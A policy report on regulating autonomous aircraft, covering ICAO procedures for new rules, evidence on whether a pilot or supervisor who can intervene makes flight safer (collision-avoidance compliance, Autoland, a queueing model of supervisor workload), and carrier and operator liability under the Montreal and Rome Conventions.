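Technical discussions at ICAO have begun to cover machines that make decisions, mostly in air traffic management. At the 2025 Assembly, Singapore, the United Arab Emirates and several industry bodies presented a plan called the Complete Air Traffic System. One sponsor, CANSO, represents air navigation service providers.

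A companion paper on flight rules addresses autonomy more directly. Aircraft now fly under either visual or instrument flight rules. CANSO's *CATS CONOPS and Flight Rules Think Paper anchor ICAO Assembly dialogue* (2025) argues that both sets belong to a different era and must change to accommodate "machine-led decision-making" and a mix of human and digital operations. This is nearly the opposite of IFALPA's position that new aircraft should fit into the existing system.

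The Assembly's Technical Commission did not adopt the plan. It encouraged the sponsors and others to send proposals to ICAO's expert groups, which could consider the plan when revising ICAO's global concept for air traffic management, its Global Air Navigation Plan and its work on air taxis. ICAO's *Technical Commission Report* (2025) also records agreement to update the Global Air Navigation Plan every six years, so a proposal that misses one edition could be delayed by up to six years.

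ICAO's study group on advanced air mobility, the field that includes air taxis, coordinates with the legal study group. That should help, because air taxi companies are among the most likely to want flights with no pilot. The Assembly also planned a task force on artificial intelligence to develop certification systems and ways to evaluate performance, according to Mexico Business News' *ICAO Assembly Adopts Global Frameworks for Aviation Safety*. Its work could eventually contribute to an airworthiness Standard for autonomous aircraft. But a method for certifying software would still leave open whom a controller should call and whom a State should prosecute.

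### Four routes to new rules

ICAO and its member States have four main ways to deal with autonomous flight. The times in the table are estimates based on comparable ICAO work.

| Route | Procedure | Majority | Likely time | Main problem left over |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reinterpret "pilot" | The Legal Committee prepares a reading; the Council or Assembly endorses it | Ordinary majority | 1 to 5 years | No minimum standard for the aircraft |
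| Add to the Annexes | A panel drafts; the Air Navigation Commission reviews; the Council adopts | Two-thirds of the Council | About 3 years for a short package; 15 or more for a full set | States can still refuse flights and file differences |
| Amend the Convention | The Assembly adopts; States ratify | Two-thirds of the Assembly, then at least two-thirds of States | 10 to 14 years | States that do not ratify stay under the old text |
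| Special authorizations and agreements | Each State on the route consents | No ICAO vote | Depends on the States | The high seas |

### Reinterpreting "pilot"

The Legal Committee's mandate includes interpreting the Chicago Convention, which can take years. A task force on Article 12, which requires States to enforce the rules of the air, began in 2021, and the Committee endorsed its non-binding practical guidance in October 2026. In 2025, the Assembly asked for a legal review of Article 15, which covers airport and navigation charges. When the Committee discussed it a year later, States still disagreed about what the article obliges them to do.

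A wider meaning of "pilot" could also cause problems. If a supervisor on the ground counted as a pilot under Article 8, an autonomous aircraft with a supervisor would no longer count as pilotless. Other States could then lose their right to demand special authorization, which few would accept. If Article 32 used the same meaning, the supervisor would need a pilot's licence. Treating the operator as the pilot would be even harder to reconcile with Article 32, because a company cannot pass the medical assessment required for a licence.

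ICAO could avoid these results by keeping the treaty's wording and widening the definition of "pilot in command" in the Annexes. But this would no longer be the quick route, because a new definition has to go through the full procedure for amending an Annex.

### Adding provisions to the Annexes

The Council recently grew from 36 to 40 members (Gibertini, 2026, *ICAO Hosts Air Transport Conference, Elects New Council Members*), so the two-thirds majority needed to adopt an Annex is now 27 votes. After adoption, States normally have at least three months to object, and the text takes effect unless a majority of them, 97 of 193, register disapproval.

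ICAO's rules for remotely piloted aircraft are the best guide to the timing of standards for autonomous flight. The table shows the time elapsed since September 2009, when the study group decided to focus on remotely piloted aircraft.

| Milestone | Date | Years since the decision |
|---|---|---|
| First Standards, in Annexes 2 and 7 | March 2012 | 2.5 |
| Licensing provisions apply | November 2022 | 13.2 |
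| Council adopts Annex 6 Part IV | March 2024 | 14.5 |
| Original date for applying Part IV | November 2026 | 17.2 |
| Date recommended after the delay | November 2030 | 21.2 |

If ICAO decided in January 2027 to write equivalent rules for autonomous aircraft and worked at the same pace, the Council would adopt them in mid-2041 and States would apply them from early 2044. A delay like the one recommended for Part IV would postpone their application to 2048.

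ICAO might write standards for autonomous aircraft faster than it did for remotely piloted ones. An aircraft that accepts no commands needs no rules on remote pilot stations or handovers between pilots, and ICAO could reuse much of its work on detecting and avoiding traffic. But regulators have not yet agreed how to assure software that learns from data, and finished operating rules may have to wait for other Annexes, as Part IV did.

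ICAO could move faster by following the model of its 2012 package, which contained general rules and a procedure for requesting authorization and left the detailed requirements for later. A similar package could specify who holds the duties of a pilot in command, list what an operator must submit in place of a pilot's licence, and set conditions for crossing the high seas. Annex 2 already has a separate appendix for free balloons, so there is precedent for adding one for another kind of aircraft without a pilot.

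A short package would give States a common list of questions to ask without committing ICAO to requirements for software that may soon be obsolete. It would not establish minimum airworthiness standards, so States would still have no duty to accept each other's certificates. It still seems the best compromise between the two camps, although ICAO would first have to assign the drafting to someone.

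States could adopt national rules before the international start date. The Civil Aviation Authority of Fiji issued its national version of Part IV in February 2025, less than a year after the Council adopted ICAO's text. Early national rules would differ less if they were based on a common text. But a State could still notify ICAO that its rules differ, except over the high seas, or refuse a flight under Article 8.

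### Amending the Convention

Amending the Chicago Convention is slow even when there is little opposition, as ICAO's most recent amendments show. In October 2016 States signed protocols to enlarge the Council and the Air Navigation Commission. Each needed 128 ratifications. By June 2024 they had 95, according to ICAO's *Report on Agenda Item 2* from that year's Legal Committee session, and in September 2025 they were still nine short. The Council's enlargement took about ten years to take effect, and Article 3 bis took 14.

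An amendment to the Chicago Convention would need ratification by at least 129 of ICAO's 193 member States, and it would bind only the States that ratified it. An autonomous aircraft could therefore take off from a State that had accepted the new text and land in one where the old text still applied.

The Convention is also too general to contain the technical rules, so ICAO would have to write those in the Annexes anyway. An amendment could remove a State's right to refuse pilotless flights more securely than an Annex could, but States have shown little interest in giving up that right. They could also consent to these flights in advance without changing the treaty. In 2018 the Secretariat was already working on a proposal to add a blanket authorization for uncrewed aircraft to Annex 2.

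### Special authorizations and agreements between States

The remaining option is to keep using Article 8. Two neighbouring States could approve a cargo route, recognize each other's certificates and agree on what happens if the aircraft has to divert. They would not need a vote at ICAO and could change the terms as they learned more. This is probably the most practical approach for the first few international services.

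Authorizing autonomous flights through bilateral agreements becomes more difficult as more countries take part. Ten States would need 45 agreements to cover every pair, and all 193 ICAO member States would need 18,528. A regional agreement would reduce the number, but an aircraft leaving the region would still need permission from every other State on its route.

Flights over the high seas are a harder problem, and small drones are an example. Many lack the certificate of airworthiness that Article 31 requires because they never go through normal type certification. In September 2024, the legal study group supported new Standards for certifying them another way. A year later, the Assembly agreed to speed up measures for uncrewed aircraft and air taxis over the high seas, "including interim solutions", according to Unmanned Airspace's *ICAO Assembly agrees to expedite UAS and AAM development*.

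Autonomy Global's *The Invisible Legal Wall Blocking Drone Operations Over the High Seas* reports support for an interim framework by the end of 2026. But a delegate with eight years' experience on an ICAO panel warned that States might not receive formal guidance until 2027 or 2028, and that nothing might be operational until 2029 or 2030. On that estimate, ICAO would take 11 or 12 years from the 2018 US proposal to solve a narrower problem than autonomous flight.

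Operators that fly without waiting for a clear rule could later have to stop. According to an employee of the drone manufacturer General Atomics, the company routinely flew remotely piloted aircraft over the high seas until the FAA raised a policy concern in the early 2020s. An autonomous cargo service could lose its ocean routes in the same way after its operator had already bought the aircraft.

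## Whether a person able to intervene makes flight safer

Requiring a person who can intervene improves safety only if that person prevents more accidents than they cause. This depends on how often the automation encounters a danger it cannot resolve, how often the person can act in time, how often the action works, and how often the person causes an accident on an otherwise safe flight.

Suppose, with invented figures, that an aircraft's automation fails to resolve ten dangers in a million flights, each of which would otherwise cause an accident. A person who can act in time in 80% of those cases, and succeeds in half of them, prevents four accidents. If that person also causes one accident in a million flights, there are three fewer accidents in total. If they can act in time in only 20% of cases, they prevent one accident and cause one, so they make the aircraft no safer.

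A pilot in the cockpit, a remote pilot and a supervisor of twenty aircraft may be equally skilled, but they differ greatly in how often they can intervene in time. Much of the evidence comes from airliners with two pilots on board, so it does not apply directly to remote pilots or supervisors.

### How often airline crews deal with malfunctions

Pilots' advocates often cite a finding that crews deal with an aircraft malfunction on 20% of normal flights. The finding comes from Line Operations Safety Audits, in which trained observers record what happens on a sample of an airline's ordinary flights. A working group from the US regulator and industry used audit data from 9,155 flights worldwide in the FAA's *OUFPMS Report*, a 2013 study of how crews use autopilots and related systems. The observers also recorded adverse weather as a threat on almost 60% of flights, and only one flight in ten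 went as the crew had originally planned and programmed it.

These audits are good evidence that pilots regularly do work that current automation does not do. They do not show how many accidents the pilots prevented, because many malfunctions are minor and crews handle most of them with a checklist. Crews may also fly more carefully when an observer is watching.

The Air Line Pilots Association (ALPA), a pilots' union, derived a much larger number from the same finding. In what ALPA called a thought exercise, its paper *The Important Data You Don't See* (2024) combined the 20% figure with worldwide jet data from 2007 to 2016, when there were about 629,000 successful flights for every accident. That gives about 126,000 flights with a malfunction for every accident. If human error contributes to 80% of accidents, a commonly cited share, pilots intervened about 157,000 times for every accident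 involving human error.

ALPA concluded that pilots had kept flights safe on each of those occasions, but nobody knows how many of the flights would have crashed without them. The number is more useful as a break-even point. Suppose replacing pilots eliminated every accident involving human error, and malfunctions were the only problem pilots solved. The replacement would still have to safely handle all but one in every 157,000 flights with a malfunction, or flying would become more dangerous. Both assumptions favour the replacement, so the real requirement would be stricter.

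### Crews that averted a disaster and crews that caused one

The FAA working group also reviewed 26 accidents and 20 major incidents, which are events that fell short of an accident but that investigators formally examined. Malfunctions were a threat in more than half of the incidents but a factor in only 15% of the accidents (about four). The group regarded the incidents as cases in which crews had coped, so the difference suggests that crews usually stop a malfunction from becoming an accident. However, the samples are small, and the group warned that its percentages do not apply to accidents in general.

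The same 26 accidents are also evidence against relying on pilots. Investigators found manual flying errors in over 60% of them. In more than half, the pilots were "out of the control loop", meaning they had become peripheral to the flight and were not ready to take over. In about a quarter, they had trusted the automation too much.

*The Contributions of Human Operators to Safety and Risk Mitigation* (Sarter, Panesar and Bhardwaj, 2023) examines 14 accidents in which the crew prevented the worst outcome. In one of them, United Airlines flight 232 in 1989, an engine failure disabled all the hydraulics that moved the flight controls. No procedure covered this failure, so the crew worked out by trial and error how to steer with the thrust of the two remaining engines. Most of the people on board survived the crash landing.

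Sarter and her colleagues identified four kinds of problem that will probably still require pilots for the foreseeable future:

- a hidden fault that causes serious structural damage in flight
- unexpected behaviour caused by a hidden software fault
- a problem that nobody anticipated
- so many alerts from interconnected systems that someone has to decide which ones matter

The list is plausible, but its accidents were chosen because the crew succeeded, so it cannot show how often crews succeed. The researchers also compared several cases in which engines stopped, some of which ended badly. In 2015, for example, the crew of TransAsia Airways flight 235 lost one engine after take-off, shut down the working one by mistake and crashed.

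Some rescues depend on both people and software. When birds disabled both engines of US Airways flight 1549 in 2009, the captain chose to land on the Hudson River instead of trying to reach an airport. US investigators concluded that this gave the people on board the best chance of survival. They also credited the aircraft's software that helps prevent a stall by keeping the pilot from raising the nose too far.

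*Flightcrew Response to Aircraft System Failures* (Chandra, Sparko and Kendra, 2023) compares that flight and two Qantas emergencies with the crashes of Lion Air flight 610 and Ethiopian Airlines flight 302. In both crashes, a faulty sensor caused the Boeing 737 MAX's software to push the nose down repeatedly, and the crews could not regain control. The researchers found that experienced crews made well-reasoned and well-timed decisions, and that time pressure affected how crews responded. They called their observations "somewhat speculative" because they had only 20 voluntary incident reports and five accidents, which their FAA sponsors had chosen.

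The Lion Air aircraft had the same problem on its previous flight. With help from an off-duty pilot in the cockpit, that crew switched off the electric motor that was moving the tail surface and landed safely. Their action attracted worldwide attention only because the aircraft crashed on its next flight.

### Why accident records miss routine rescues

Investigators examine failures closely but seldom record successes. *Human Performance Contributions to Safety in Commercial Aviation* (Holbrook, Stewart and colleagues, 2019) compares this with a problem that the statistician Abraham Wald solved in the Second World War. Engineers had mapped the bullet holes on returning aircraft and wanted to put armour where the holes were. Wald pointed out that aircraft hit elsewhere had not returned, so the armour was needed where the returning aircraft had no holes.

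Accident records have the opposite bias, because they omit flights on which a pilot noticed a problem and corrected it. The finding that human error contributes to up to 80% of accidents therefore doesn't mean that removing people would prevent that many. Pilots interviewed for the NASA study saw adapting to disturbances as part of the job, which makes them less likely to report it.

But not all of the missing flights are evidence in favour of pilots. An automatic system may also correct a pilot's mistake without anyone opening an investigation, and crews sometimes depart from a procedure for no good reason and still land safely. Holbrook and colleagues cite an analysis of more than 10 million flights into 32 US airports, in which only 12.4% stayed fully within the vertical and lateral limits of the published arrival route. Some crews may have been avoiding storms, but flight tracks alone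 are not enough to tell a sensible deviation from an error.

### Crews that disregard collision warnings

Collision avoidance allows a fairer comparison between people and machines, because both the system's instruction and the crew's response can be recorded. Airliners carry a Traffic Alert and Collision Avoidance System (TCAS), which first warns the crew about nearby traffic. If a collision becomes likely, it issues a "resolution advisory", an instruction such as "climb" or "descend". When both aircraft have TCAS, the two systems coordinate their instructions so that the aircraft move apart.

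On the night of 1 July 2002, a Tupolev flying from Moscow to Barcelona and a Boeing cargo aircraft bound for Brussels approached each other over southern Germany. The air traffic controller in Zurich noticed the conflict late and told the Tupolev's crew to descend. TCAS then instructed the Tupolev's crew to climb and the Boeing's crew to descend. The Boeing's crew complied, but the Tupolev's crew kept following the controller's instruction to descend. The aircraft collided near Überlingen 36 seconds after TCAS first instructed the Boeing's crew to descend, killing all 71 people on the two aircraft, according to the German BFU's *Investigation Report AX001-1-2/02* (2004).

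MiGFlug's *Überlingen* quotes the investigators' conclusion that the aircraft would not have collided if both crews had obeyed TCAS. A Tupolev that obeyed the system automatically would have climbed. The accident is therefore strong evidence that human intervention can cause a collision that correct automated instructions would have prevented.

The Überlingen collision is weaker evidence about what happens when the rules are clear. The BFU also blamed incomplete and partly contradictory rules on TCAS, and the Swiss air navigation company, which for years had allowed one controller to work alone at night while the other rested. The Tupolev's crew received conflicting instructions from TCAS and the controller, and had no consistent rule for choosing between them. In November 2003, ICAO changed its rules so that a TCAS resolution advisory takes precedence over a controller's instruction.

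Crews still often fail to follow the advisories. *The assessment of pilot compliance with TCAS RAs* (Michalski and Drozdowski, 2022) used a year of radar data from the busiest part of European airspace, covering over nine million flight hours, to assess 1,176 initial advisories that lasted at least eight seconds. Only 38% counted as followed, and crews did not follow another 58% or flew in the opposite direction, according to the researchers' summary, *What's Going On Up There*. Compliance was much better after twelve seconds, but crews still flew almost a third of the advisories incorrectly.

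The eight-second test is harsh because a pilot who responded exactly as in ICAO's standard model would narrowly fail it. The model allows five seconds for the pilot to react, and an aircraft in level flight then needs another 3.1 seconds to reach the required rate of descent, for a total of 8.1 seconds. The researchers therefore added a second method that accounts for reaction time and the aircraft's initial movement, and they still found many incorrect responses.

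Opposite responses are harder to excuse, because the crew moves towards the danger. IFATCA, the controllers' federation, puts them at 34% of all advisories, while FlightGlobal reports up to 22% for instructions to climb or descend. The study did not investigate why crews responded as they did, and some may have seen the other aircraft and judged it no threat. But correct responses increased the vertical distance between aircraft and incorrect ones reduced it, so on average the crews who responded incorrectly did not choose a better manoeuvre than the one advised.

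Automating the response should therefore help. In computer modelling by SESAR JU, a European partnership for air traffic research, automatic responses made TCAS significantly safer if they began within four seconds, regardless of the share of pilots assumed to comply. This supports automating one urgent task, which is compatible even with ICAO's case for remote pilots, but it does not show that an aircraft can do without a pilot for the rest of the flight.

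### Automatic systems that have saved aircraft

The Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System, or Auto GCAS, takes control of a fighter jet that is about to hit the ground. It compares the aircraft's predicted path with a terrain map, waits until the last moment, then rolls the wings level and pulls up. The pilot does not need to do anything but can override the system. Lockheed Martin's *Auto GCAS* credits the system with saving 12 F-16s and 13 pilots since late 2014. The Air Force Research Laboratory's *Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance* gives 11 aircraft and 12 pilots, probably because it predates the latest rescue.

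These organizations developed the system, and they report its rescues but not how often it activates unnecessarily. Even so, the individual cases are convincing. Edwards AFB, a US Air Force test base, describes a trainee who lost consciousness during a high-speed manoeuvre, and the system pulled the F-16 away from the ground. An unconscious pilot could not have recovered the aircraft, so it would almost certainly have crashed without the automation.

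Garmin's Autoland performs a longer task, landing a small aircraft when its pilot cannot. It was first used in a real emergency on 20 December 2025, when it landed a Beechcraft King Air at Rocky Mountain Metropolitan Airport near Denver. *Small plane lands itself safely with Autoland system* (Sweeney and Ali, 2025) quotes the FAA's statement that the pilot had lost communication with air traffic control and that an emergency landing system had activated.

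Both pilots were conscious when Garmin's Autoland activated on their King Air B200, according to Flying's *Garmin's Autoland Passes First Real-World Test*, though early reports could suggest that it had rescued an incapacitated crew. The system activated automatically after the cabin lost pressure at 23,000 feet, and the pilots chose to monitor it because conditions were complex. In a statement, the aircraft's operator praised their "exceptional judgment" (Thurber, 2025, *King Air B200 Lands After Garmin Autoland Activation*).

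The landing shows that automation can complete an emergency approach in ordinary airspace. It is weak evidence of reliability, because one success in one attempt is compatible with a success rate as low as 5% (at 95% confidence). Garmin's test flights are better evidence of how well the system flies, although they cannot include every real emergency. The King Air's pilots could have taken over if Autoland had made a mistake, so the flight did not test how safe Autoland is when nobody can intervene.

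Both systems also protect against dangers that exist because the pilot is on board. A remote pilot does not lose consciousness when an aircraft turns sharply or its cabin loses pressure. Some of the rescues are therefore evidence for automation over a pilot in the cockpit, but not over a pilot on the ground.

### What changes when the pilot is on the ground

A remote pilot can help only while the command link works. Suppose, with invented figures, that a link fails once every 50 flight hours for an average of three minutes, so that it is unavailable 0.1% of the time. If emergencies occurred independently of link failures, a remote pilot would be out of contact in only one emergency in a thousand.

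But emergencies and link failures are not always independent. An electrical fault might disable both the navigation system and the radio, and a storm might damage an aircraft while weakening its signal. If 5% of emergencies also cut the link, the pilot would be out of contact in 50 emergencies in a thousand. The link can therefore fail more often in emergencies than its average failure rate suggests.

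The consequences of losing the link also depend on what the aircraft is doing. A three-minute outage may not matter while the aircraft is cruising over the sea, because it can continue along its programmed route. The same outage near an airport may force controllers to move other traffic. Since the aircraft must be able to fly alone when its link fails, the remote pilot is useful for problems that the automation cannot handle and that leave enough time for help.

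Signal delay is a smaller problem for a remote pilot making decisions than for one flying by hand. A signal sent through a satellite in geostationary orbit takes roughly a quarter of a second to travel about 36,000 km up and the same distance down. Receiving a picture and sending a command back therefore takes about half a second, excluding processing. ICAO expects a pilot to react to a collision warning within five seconds, and the delay adds a tenth to that time. It hardly affects a choice between two airports, but it could make a landing in gusty wind very difficult to fly by hand.

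Loss of awareness is probably harder to solve. Chandra and colleagues note that pilots may recognize a malfunction from what they see, hear, feel or smell, such as an engine's vibration or an explosion. A remote pilot has only what the aircraft's sensors collect and the link carries. If a sensor gives a false reading, the pilot may have no independent way to notice. The FAA working group found that pilots fell out of the control loop even when aboard the aircraft, so distance may make an existing problem worse.

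Researchers cannot easily isolate these effects using accident rates for remotely piloted fleets. A military drone may crash more often than an airliner because it has one engine, cheaper components or a more dangerous mission. To measure how a remote pilot affects safety, researchers would need to compare similar aircraft on similar flights, with and without a person able to intervene. They would also need to count the faults that pilots corrected, or the comparison would have the same bias as airline accident records.

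### One person watching twenty aircraft

A person supervising several aircraft has the same problems as a remote pilot, and may also be busy with one aircraft when another needs help. Queueing theory, the mathematics of waiting for service, gives a first estimate of how often this happens.

Suppose one supervisor watches twenty aircraft, and each needs help once every ten hours on average. The supervisor then receives an average of two requests an hour. If each takes six minutes on average, the supervisor is busy for about twelve minutes an hour, or 20% of the time.

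The simplest model assumes that requests arrive at random and independently, that the time each takes varies randomly around the average, and that the supervisor deals with them one at a time in order of arrival. The mean wait is then

0.2 ÷ (10 − 2) = 0.025 hours, or 1.5 minutes,

where 10 is the number of requests the supervisor could handle in an hour of continuous work and 2 is the number that arrive.

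In this model, 80% of requests get help immediately and the other 20% wait an average of 7.5 minutes, so the average across all requests is 1.5 minutes. About one request in ten waits more than five minutes. That delay may be acceptable for a drone that can hover while someone checks a blocked landing site, but help would come too late for a drone about to hit a crane.

The estimate is also sensitive to how quickly the supervisor understands each problem. If they need extra time to work out what an unfamiliar aircraft is doing, and each request takes eight minutes instead of six, the mean wait almost doubles, to 2.9 minutes.

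The calculation fails in a storm because the requests are no longer independent. If the storm hits all twenty aircraft at once and each takes exactly six minutes to handle, the supervisor has two hours of work. The last aircraft waits 114 minutes, and the average wait is 57 minutes. If each aircraft has enough battery to wait ten minutes, the supervisor reaches only two of them in time.

Long-term averages hide this. If such a storm occurs once every 100 hours, it adds only 20 requests to the usual 200 and raises the supervisor's workload from 20% to 22%. The simple formula gives a mean wait of 1.7 minutes, but the true mean is more than 6.5 minutes because the 20 storm requests wait so long.

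A company could add supervisors. The table shows how teams of different sizes would cope with the same storm and how busy each member would be on an ordinary day.

| Supervisors for 20 aircraft | Mean wait in the storm | Longest wait | Aircraft helped within 10 minutes | Time each is busy on an ordinary day |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 57 minutes | 114 minutes | 2 | 20% |
| 2 | 27 minutes | 54 minutes | 4 | 10% |
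| 4 | 12 minutes | 24 minutes | 8 | 5% |
| 10 | 3 minutes | 6 minutes | 20 | 2% |

Ten supervisors could help every drone in time, but on an ordinary day each would be busy for only about one minute an hour. People are poor at staying alert with so little to do, and employing ten supervisors would use up most of the company's savings from automation. The alternative is to make the drones land safely in a storm without help, and then the supervisor would no longer be the main protection against storms.

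Regulators that approve a ratio of aircraft to supervisors have to decide which of these cases they are approving. One supervisor for twenty aircraft may be safe for light drones that can land themselves over farmland but unsafe for air taxis above a city. The approved ratio alone is weak evidence that one person can rescue twenty aircraft, because the regulator may have expected the aircraft to rarely need rescuing.

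Simulator experiments can test human limits that the queueing model leaves out, such as fatigue, confusion between aircraft and missed alerts. They are less useful for estimating how often problems occur, because researchers choose the problems and participants usually expect something to go wrong. An experiment in which supervisors handle one failure at a time could also make a ratio of aircraft to supervisors look safer than it would be in a storm that affects several aircraft at once.

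### Measurements that would settle the question

Accident statistics would take too long to collect, as with EHang's trial flights. Holbrook and colleagues put the chance of being in a fatal accident on a commercial jet passenger flight at 2 in 10 million. To show that it was at least that safe, an autonomous airliner would need about 15 million flights without a fatal accident, and its designers would have changed the software many times by then.

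Researchers could learn more quickly from events that happen before accidents. They would need to measure:

- **Problems the automation cannot resolve.** Airlines could run autonomous software on data from ordinary flights without letting it control the aircraft, then compare its choices with the crew's. To show that it met the break-even rate of one failure in 157,000 malfunctions, the software would need to handle about 471,000 malfunctions without a failure. At one malfunction in every five flights, that is about 2.4 million flights. Where the software and the crew chose differently, a simulator would have to show what the software's choice would have led to.
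- **Harmful interventions.** Reviewers should count the occasions on which a person made a safe situation worse, using the same standard as for rescues. They should judge each decision without knowing how the flight ended.
- **Link availability during emergencies.** Operators should report how often the link worked when a pilot was needed, along with the length of each outage and the phase of flight.
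- **The supervisor's slowest responses.** Regulators need to compare the time that each problem allows with the time that help takes to arrive, especially when several aircraft have problems together. An average response time would hide the cases that matter most.

Researchers could adapt a NASA and FAA experiment on smaller airline crews. According to the Flight Safety Foundation, 36 airline pilots in 18 crews flew normal and emergency scenarios in a Boeing 737-800 simulator. The researchers compared two pilots in the cockpit, one pilot with a resting colleague who could return on request, and one pilot alone. A similar experiment could present the same failures to a pilot on board, a remote pilot, a person supervising twenty aircraft, and software that nobody can override. It should include failures that the software's designers had not seen, because those are the strongest reason for keeping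 a person involved.

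## Who would be liable when nobody was flying

After a fatal air crash, a company can owe victims compensation without having done anything wrong, but punishment for a serious crime normally requires proof that a particular person or company was at fault. Removing the pilot therefore causes more problems for prosecutors than for victims seeking compensation.

Liability treaties make the airline or the operator pay victims first, whoever was flying. Kazakhstan argued at ICAO's 2025 Assembly that these treaties assume human control and that it is uncertain how they apply to autonomous flights. This argument is mostly wrong about who pays first. It is stronger on how much an airline owes a passenger's family when software made the fatal decision, and on who ultimately bears the cost.

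### Passengers and cargo

The Montreal Convention of 1999 sets an airline's liability for passengers, baggage and cargo on international flights. It had 140 member States in October 2024, according to ICAO's *International air travel liability limits set to increase, enhancing customer compensation* (2024). ICAO's *Chronological List of Ratifications and Other Depositary Activities* (2026) shows that Turkmenistan and Grenada joined in 2026.

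The Convention places liability on the "carrier", the company that undertakes to transport passengers or goods. The ICAO Secretariat concluded in a 2015 study that the Convention covers remotely piloted aircraft, because it requires only that an "aircraft" perform the carriage, and ICAO's definition of an aircraft does not require a pilot on board. The same reasoning applies to autonomous aircraft. Stovold and Wilson likewise observe that the Convention regulates carriers, not the technology they use.

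A carrier is liable for a passenger's death or bodily injury if an "accident" on board or during boarding or disembarking caused it. The Convention does not define the word. Courts in many countries follow the US Supreme Court's 1985 decision in *Air France v. Saks*, which defined an accident as an unexpected or unusual event external to the passenger. Kazakhstan asked what an accident would be when no human is present. Under the *Saks* definition, a crash or a sudden swerve that breaks a passenger's arm is an accident whether a person or a computer was flying.

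Liability for medical emergencies is less clear. In *Olympic Airways v. Husain* (2004), the same court found that an accident had occurred when a flight attendant repeatedly refused to move an asthmatic passenger away from smokers, and the passenger died. A crewless air taxi has nobody to refuse a request. If a passenger collapses and the software flies past a hospital to the original destination, the family would have to argue that this was unusual or unexpected, and the carrier could reply that the aircraft continues to its planned destination on every flight.

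For each passenger killed or injured, the carrier is strictly liable for up to 151,880 Special Drawing Rights (SDR), the International Monetary Fund's unit of account. ICAO's *2024 Revised Limits of Liability Under the Montreal Convention 1999* (2024) gives this figure, which has applied since 28 December 2024 and was worth about US$202,500 at the October 2024 exchange rate. The carrier must pay this first part of any damages even if it proves that it was careful, although a court can reduce the amount if the passenger's own negligence contributed to the injury.

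Compensation for death or injury has no upper limit, and IATA (2024), the airlines' trade association, tells its members to say so on tickets. But the carrier can avoid paying anything above 151,880 SDR if it proves that neither it nor its "servants or agents" were negligent or otherwise at fault, or that a third party was solely to blame. The South African law firm Deneys therefore calls the figure a threshold.

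Liability for cargo is simpler, because the carrier is liable without proof of fault unless it can show one of a few specific causes, such as defective goods, poor packing or war, and none of these depends on a pilot. Compensation is capped at 26 SDR per kilogram, according to FIATA's *Air Freight Alert* (2024). The owner of a lost 10 kg parcel would therefore receive at most about $350 unless the sender had declared a higher value. Stovold and Wilson report that many expect highly automated flight to spread first through cargo, where the present rules need the least adjustment.

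### The negligence defence when software decides

Suppose an airline pilot carelessly turns towards a mountain and the aircraft crashes. The pilot is the airline's servant, so the airline cannot prove that its servants were not negligent and must compensate the passengers' families in full.

If software made the same turn, it could not be negligent or be anyone's servant, because software is not a person in law. The carrier could argue that it bought a certified aircraft, maintained it properly, installed every update and launched it in permitted weather. If a court agreed, each family would receive at most about $202,500 from the carrier, however large its loss. The family would be entitled to its full loss if a pilot had made the same mistake, and this difference is the most serious weakness in the present law for passengers.

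The carrier would still have to prove its case, which may be difficult. The ICAO Secretariat quotes the air law scholar Paul Dempsey on a similar defence in a 2009 treaty. Dempsey expected that after a catastrophic accident "there likely will be little evidence of the absence of negligence". An autonomous aircraft's records might provide that evidence by showing that every component and every employee performed as required and that the software made a choice nobody had anticipated.

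A court could also decide that the software supplier was the carrier's agent, in which case the supplier's negligence would defeat the defence. Courts have treated outside companies as agents when they perform part of the carrier's work, such as ground handling. A supplier that plans each route from its own servers arguably performs part of that work, while a company that sold the software once is more like a manufacturer. A family's compensation could therefore depend on the carrier's contract with the supplier.

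Courts could instead ask whether a careful pilot would have made the turn. This would preserve the protection passengers have now, but judges would have to stretch the Convention's wording, which refers to the fault of the carrier, its servants and its agents. States could solve the problem with a short protocol making carriers responsible for an automated system's decisions as if an employee had made them.

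### People on the ground

A bystander has no contract with the airline, so a different treaty applies. Under the *Convention on Damage Caused by Foreign Aircraft to Third Parties* (1952), known as the Rome Convention, a victim on the ground is entitled to compensation "upon proof only" that an aircraft in flight, or something falling from it, caused the damage. The victim does not have to prove how the aircraft was flown. The operator pays, and the registered owner counts as the operator unless the owner proves otherwise.

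Only 51 States were parties to the *Convention on Damage Caused by Foreign Aircraft to Third Parties* in October 2022, according to ICAO's status list. The United Kingdom and France signed it but never ratified it, and Canada, Australia and Nigeria withdrew. The treaty applies only when an aircraft from one member State causes damage in another.

One common explanation is that the compensation is too low. For an aircraft of up to 1,000 kg, the 1952 text limits the total for all victims to 500,000 gold francs, which the ICAO Secretariat converted in 2015 to about $40,000. That conversion appears to use an official gold price from the 1970s. The limit equals about 948 ounces of gold, so at an illustrative market price of $4,000 an ounce it would be worth $3.8 million, about 95 times as much, and a court would have to choose between the two amounts.

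The Rome Convention also prevents victims from suing the operator, the owner or their staff for more compensation under ordinary negligence law, unless the harm was deliberate. A country with generous national rules could therefore leave bystanders worse off by joining the treaty.

In 2009 States adopted a replacement, the General Risks Convention, which limits an operator's liability to 1.5 million SDR (about $2 million) for an aircraft weighing between 500 and 1,000 kg. The operator would have to pay more unless it could prove it was not negligent, so the question about software's decisions would arise here too. The treaty needs 35 ratifications and has not entered into force. Verdragenbank's *Convention on Compensation for Damage Caused by Aircraft to Third Parties*, a Dutch treaty record, lists ratifications but gives no dates of entry into force. ICAO does not seem to be pressing States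 to ratify it, since neither this treaty nor the Rome Convention is among those it urges them to join in its *Current Information for States on Ratification Matters* (2026).

Most bystanders therefore depend on national law. In the UK, the owner of an aircraft, or a company that leases it long term, is strictly liable for damage on the ground, according to the Law Commission. Australia has strict liability with no upper limit, and the ICAO Secretariat notes that a 2009 government review found "no evidence" that this was holding back aviation. The Dominican Republic's civil code makes people responsible for harm caused by things in their charge, as the country explained in ICAO's *Provisions on Civil Liability for Remotely Piloted Aircraft (RPA) Operations* (2024). In many US states, however, a bystander must prove negligence, which is harder without a pilot whose conduct a court can examine.

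Autonomy may also make it harder to identify the operator. Under the Rome Convention, the operator is normally whoever is using the aircraft. But if the person who supplied it keeps "control of the navigation", that person is the operator. The ICAO Secretariat explains that courts would consider who sets the aircraft's course and gives orders about its navigation. If a manufacturer leases out air taxis and its servers set their routes, the manufacturer might be the operator, even if another company sells the tickets.

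### Defective aircraft and software

Victims can also sue the companies that made the aircraft. The Montreal and Rome Conventions limit claims against carriers and operators, but not manufacturers. Under product liability law, the victim usually has to prove that a product was defective and that the defect caused the harm, but not that the manufacturer was careless.

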